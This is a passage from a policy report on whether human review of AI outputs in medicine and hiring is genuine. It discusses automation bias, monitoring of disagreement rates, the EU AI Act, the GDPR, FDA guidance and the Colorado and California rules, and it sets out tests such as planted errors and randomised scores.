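Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers may be better placed than individual doctors to detect a malfunction, because they can track results across many patients and subgroups. Doctors who are right 80% of the time and review 500 cases would disagree with the AI in about 130 of them if it is 90% accurate, and in about 220 if it is 60% accurate. The first figure would normally vary by chance by only about 20 either way, so the hospital could see a change that no single doctor would notice over ten cases.

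To count these disagreements, the hospital needs doctors to record their own answers before they see the AI's. Cognitive forcing did not improve decisions about heart sounds, but it would produce the data for this check. A random sample of cases would be enough.

More disagreement doesn't prove that the AI has failed, because the patients may have changed or a new group of doctors may be less experienced. To find out, someone has to establish the right answer for a sample of cases. Monitoring disagreement is also a poor way to find rare failures. If the AI starts making mistakes on a kind of case that makes up one in 1,000, the overall disagreement rate will hardly change. The hospital would have to find that problem through edge-case tests or incident reports.

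Few organisations seem to publish even basic results. *Factors underpinning the performance of implemented artificial intelligence-based patient deterioration prediction systems* cites a review that found 14 such systems in use at hospitals, but a report of accuracy after introduction for only one. Hospitals may monitor the others without publishing the results, but outsiders can't tell whether they do.

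Monitoring helps only if someone can act on it. The hospital should decide in advance what level of disagreement triggers an investigation, who can switch the AI off, and how doctors will then handle the extra work. In the heart-sound experiment, participants would have been more accurate from the second block onwards if someone had switched the AI off. A hospital that has cut staff because of the AI, or whose doctors have lost practice, may not be able to switch it off safely.

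## What must an organisation show to prove that its review is real?

Laws that call for human review rarely require organisations to provide the results of planted-error or edge-case tests. Most define adequate review by its conditions, such as whether the reviewer is trained and has the authority to disagree. Several also exempt a system from stricter rules if a person reviews its output, which gives organisations a strong reason to claim that their review is genuine.

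### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as AI that screens job applicants or assesses credit. The companies that develop these systems, called providers, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must enable those people to interpret the output, override it, stop the system and "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on the output. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training, and authority".

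These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an EU law that took effect six days earlier postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists human oversight among the postponed duties. The delay gives the EU's standards bodies time to write technical standards, which may specify what providers must do to make people aware of automation bias.

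In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe that the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, but they argue that its duty of awareness neglects much of what causes the bias. Article 14 mentions automation bias only as the provider's concern. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but the deployer controls workload, training and whom it holds accountable for mistakes. A provider might also treat the duty as a simple notice that people tend to trust AI too much. Such a notice may not be enough, since Vicente and Matute's experiments with warnings had mixed results.

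Laux and Ruschemeier read Article 14 as requiring measures that reduce the bias, because oversight must be *effective*. They also think deployers should share the duty for the causes they control. But they warn that a provider could comply by making reviewers doubt every output. Wrongly rejected outputs would then harm the deployer and the people affected by the decisions.

The Act's definition of high-risk systems also takes little account of automation bias. A provider can judge for itself that its system is not high-risk, for example because the system is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review". If reviewers follow the system's output anyway, the system is still exempt from Article 14, even though the review that justified the exemption isn't genuine.

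### Proving that a reviewer was biased

A regulator would find it hard to prove a breach of the awareness duty, because awareness is a state of mind and one bad decision is seldom enough to show bias. Laux and Ruschemeier expect that repeating the review as an experiment would usually cost too much. They think courts will rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what the reviewers were told about automation bias and how quickly they decided.

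Sometimes people also disagree about the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss an AI that selects job applicants for interview. Its provider considers the selection fair if each group's success rate is at least 80% of the most successful group's. The AI selects three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is below the threshold. A reviewer who approves this selection may have deferred to the AI or may have looked at the applicants and found the selection fair. EU discrimination law doesn't oblige the reviewer to use the provider's threshold.

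Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI. They write that the "gold standard" could be to test every oversight arrangement for automation bias, but they doubt that EU bodies would require something so expensive. A cheaper option is a checklist, approved by psychologists, of the known causes of automation bias and the remedies for it. It would at least cover workload and interface design, but an organisation could complete it without learning how many errors its reviewers catch.

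### When a person's involvement is enough under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by law and consent. Article 22 does not apply if a person makes the decision, so a company might hope to avoid it by having someone sign off on the system's output.

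European data protection authorities rejected that reading in guidelines they adopted in 2018. The guidelines require oversight to be more than a "token gesture", and the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. But Laux and Ruschemeier say that the exact level of involvement is still unclear, and that an outsider can hardly ever prove whether a person really made the decision.

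In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores to lenders, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender's choice depends heavily on it. On Laux and Ruschemeier's reading, this can be true even if the lender's employee had real power to decide otherwise. An organisation could therefore comply with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR.

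Under the ruling, it matters how often a lender's staff follow the score. But careful staff would also usually agree with an accurate score, so to show that their review is real, the lender would have to test whether they decide differently when the score is wrong.

The European Data Protection Supervisor's 2025 paper, TechDispatch, comes closest to recommending such a test. One of the flawed assumptions about oversight it lists is that a decision is not automated if a person supervises the system. TechDispatch defines oversight as effective if it has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes", for example by preventing harm, and its practical suggestions include audits and sampling. The paper expressly offers no legal interpretation, so an organisation that falls short of its definition hasn't necessarily broken the law.

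### Clinical software whose basis a doctor can review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much medical software as a device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that makes recommendations to health professionals, if it meets four criteria. One is that professionals can "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that the maker does not intend them to rely mainly on the software. Another is that the software does not analyse medical images. An AI that marks tumours on mammograms is therefore still regulated as a device, however clearly it displays its reasons.

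The FDA revised its guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, in January 2026. The guidance is not binding, but it describes what the agency expects the software or its labelling to provide in plain language:

- the intended users and patients, and the information the software needs
- a summary of its method and of the data behind it
- the results of studies that tested it, including groups of patients for whom it is less reliable or untested
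- the facts about the patient that matter for the recommendation, including any missing or unexpected values

This information makes some recommendations much easier to check than others. If the software recommends a lower dose because of poor kidney function, a doctor can compare the lab result with the dosing rule. If a complex model predicts a 70% risk of sepsis, a description of its training data may help the doctor decide how much to trust the model in general, but not whether this prediction is wrong.

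The criterion also concerns whether doctors can review the basis, not whether they do. A maker could display everything listed in the guidance on a screen that nobody reads. In earlier experiments, wrong AI advice misled many radiologists and nurses even though they had the scan or the patient's data in front of them.

### Colorado's presumption about AI scores

Colorado's rules go further than the others discussed here in making organisations produce evidence. A state law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 gives people rights when an AI output "materially influences" an important decision about them, such as whether to hire them. The law would cover few hiring tools if employers could avoid it just by having a manager make the final choice, so the state's attorney general wrote rules on when an output materially influences a decision.

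The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), which the attorney general's office published in August, asked for comments on two standards. Under the first, an output would count unless its impact was "trifling, trivial, or incidental". To show that an output did not count, an employer could present evidence that the manager never saw it or had recorded an independent judgment before seeing it. The second standard was more lenient, because an output might not count if other information played a significantly larger role. The employer would have to show that the manager had analysed substantial other information and had the knowledge and authority to decide on that basis.

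The attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the text. An output is "presumed to Materially Influence" a decision if it gives a person a rank, score, classification or recommendation and the employer reviews it before or during the decision. The employer can rebut this presumption by showing that the manager independently analysed substantial other information and had the necessary expertise, authority and time. Evidence that the decision went against the AI's output also helps.

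In an example from the rules, a hiring manager looks at work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score, but the employer can probably rebut it "so long as the hiring manager can provide evidence of the review". The employer cannot rebut it if the manager simply hires the first person on a ranked list.

The rebuttal evidence closely matches the four conditions of a genuine review: knowledge, independent evidence, time and authority. Meeting them doesn't guarantee a genuine review, because people who can disagree may still defer, as the analysts in Anthropic's trial usually did. It would be better evidence if the manager recorded a judgment before seeing the score, which the first August standard mentioned, because the record would show whether the manager later changed their mind.

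The law can cover an employer that did nothing wrong, since a manager may be right to give weight to an accurate score. A covered employer has to tell a rejected applicant within 30 days what role the AI played. If the applicant asks for a human review, the employer has 45 days to complete it, and AI "may not assist". The applicant therefore gets a judgment free of the AI's influence only if they ask for it, and few may ask, as Cigna expected of its patients.

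The Colorado General Assembly also excluded tools that people use solely to summarise, organise or present information for human review. This leaves a gap, because a summary can influence a decision even if it contains no score. If an AI summary leaves out a candidate's most relevant job, a manager may reject the candidate after what looks like an independent review.

### Objections to the Colorado rules, and California's alternative

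Business groups objected to drafts of the rules mainly because of cost and timing. AFSA (2026), which represents lenders, warned that companies might have only two months to set up reviews with qualified reviewers, training, access to primary evidence and documentation. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argued that companies should get at least twelve months. Crenshaw also pointed out that the attorney general's promise to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" is not binding, and that the office had not estimated the cost of compliance.

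For now, nobody can enforce the law. Staney reported on 3 December that the rules had been adopted but were not yet final, and that a court order in a lawsuit by the AI company xAI blocks enforcement until two weeks after the judge's decision. After that, only the attorney general can enforce the law, and companies get 60 days to correct a violation.

California's rules also apply from 1 January 2027, but *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that they cover only systems that substantially replace human decisions. A system falls outside them if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The manager in Colorado's example would probably meet this test. The same hiring process could therefore fall outside California's rules but remain under Colorado's until the employer produced evidence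 of the review.

### Do review requirements legitimise flawed systems?

Under several of these rules, human review can exempt a system from other safeguards. After examining 41 policies, Ben Green criticised this use of review in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore legitimise flawed or controversial algorithms. An agency can answer criticism by pointing to the person who makes the final decision. That person then takes the blame for mistakes, while the agency and the company that sold the algorithm avoid it.

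Green proposed that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and give evidence that its planned oversight works. The public would then be able to examine the plan and approve or reject it. This would reverse the usual order, in which an agency introduces a system and then relies on its staff to catch mistakes.

One reply is to improve oversight rather than give up on it. In an earlier paper on "institutionalised distrust", Laux accepted that human overseers are often unreliable and proposed borrowing from democratic institutions, which limit people's mandates, make them justify decisions and let others challenge them. TechDispatch includes this idea among its practical approaches. It addresses the objection that one person cannot be trusted to catch every error, but additional overseers might share the first one's blind spots.

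Another reply is that people sometimes catch an AI's mistakes, as they did in the study of default judgments. Individual review can also help someone whose case is unusual, as the outside doctor's review helped Nick van Terheyden. Such cases are good reasons to keep a right to human review, but they don't show that a particular agency's reviewers will do equally well. Green's demand for evidence before adoption is therefore compatible with both replies. The demand is harder to apply to private companies, because the public has no established way to approve their systems.

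### Matching the evidence to the rules

An organisation can collect two kinds of evidence. *Records* document the conditions of a review and what the reviewer did. *Tests* measure whether reviewers respond to errors.

| Rule | Records that could support compliance | Test of whether the review works |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Interface design, instructions, training, workloads, time per decision | Planted errors and correct outputs, under normal workloads |
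| GDPR, Article 22 | What the person consulted, their authority, how often they departed from the score | The same case with different scores |
| FDA criterion | The method, data, study results and patient facts that the software displays | Doctors' accuracy on right and wrong recommendations, compared with their unassisted baseline |
| Colorado rules | Interview notes, work samples, time available, expertise, judgments made before seeing the score | The same application with different scores |
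| California rules | Training in interpreting the output, other information analysed, authority to change the decision | Applications with known scoring errors |

None of these rules expressly requires the tests in the last column. On Laux and Ruschemeier's reading, Article 14 comes closest, because a provider can hardly know that oversight is effective without measuring it. Tests of how people perform when the AI gets worse would also be relevant, because an organisation may have to rely on its reviewers most then.

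An organisation needs both tests and records to prove that its review is real. If reviewers catch 80% of planted errors, that is good evidence about the process, but a rejected applicant wants to know whether anyone read their application, and only a record of that decision can help answer this. Even a complete file for every applicant would not show that the managers' decisions depended on what was in it.

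An employer could test how much an AI score affects its managers' decisions. It could take 200 past applications from borderline candidates, remove the names, and randomly attach a high AI score to half and a low score to the other half. Managers would judge them as usual, without any effect on real applicants. Suppose they advance 60% of the applications with high scores and 35% of those with low scores. The score then changed the share advanced by about 25 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 13 points if the judgments are independent.

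This would be strong evidence that the score influences decisions, but because the scores are random, it would not show whether the influence is good or bad. To find out whether managers catch errors, the employer would also need to test them on applications for which experts agree on the right decision, some with misleading scores and some with accurate ones.

The employer may have a legal reason not to run either test. In Colorado, a 25-point effect would undermine its claim that the score hardly mattered, while interview notes and time logs would support that claim. Green's proposal would remove this choice for public agencies by requiring them to show evidence that their oversight works before using the algorithm.
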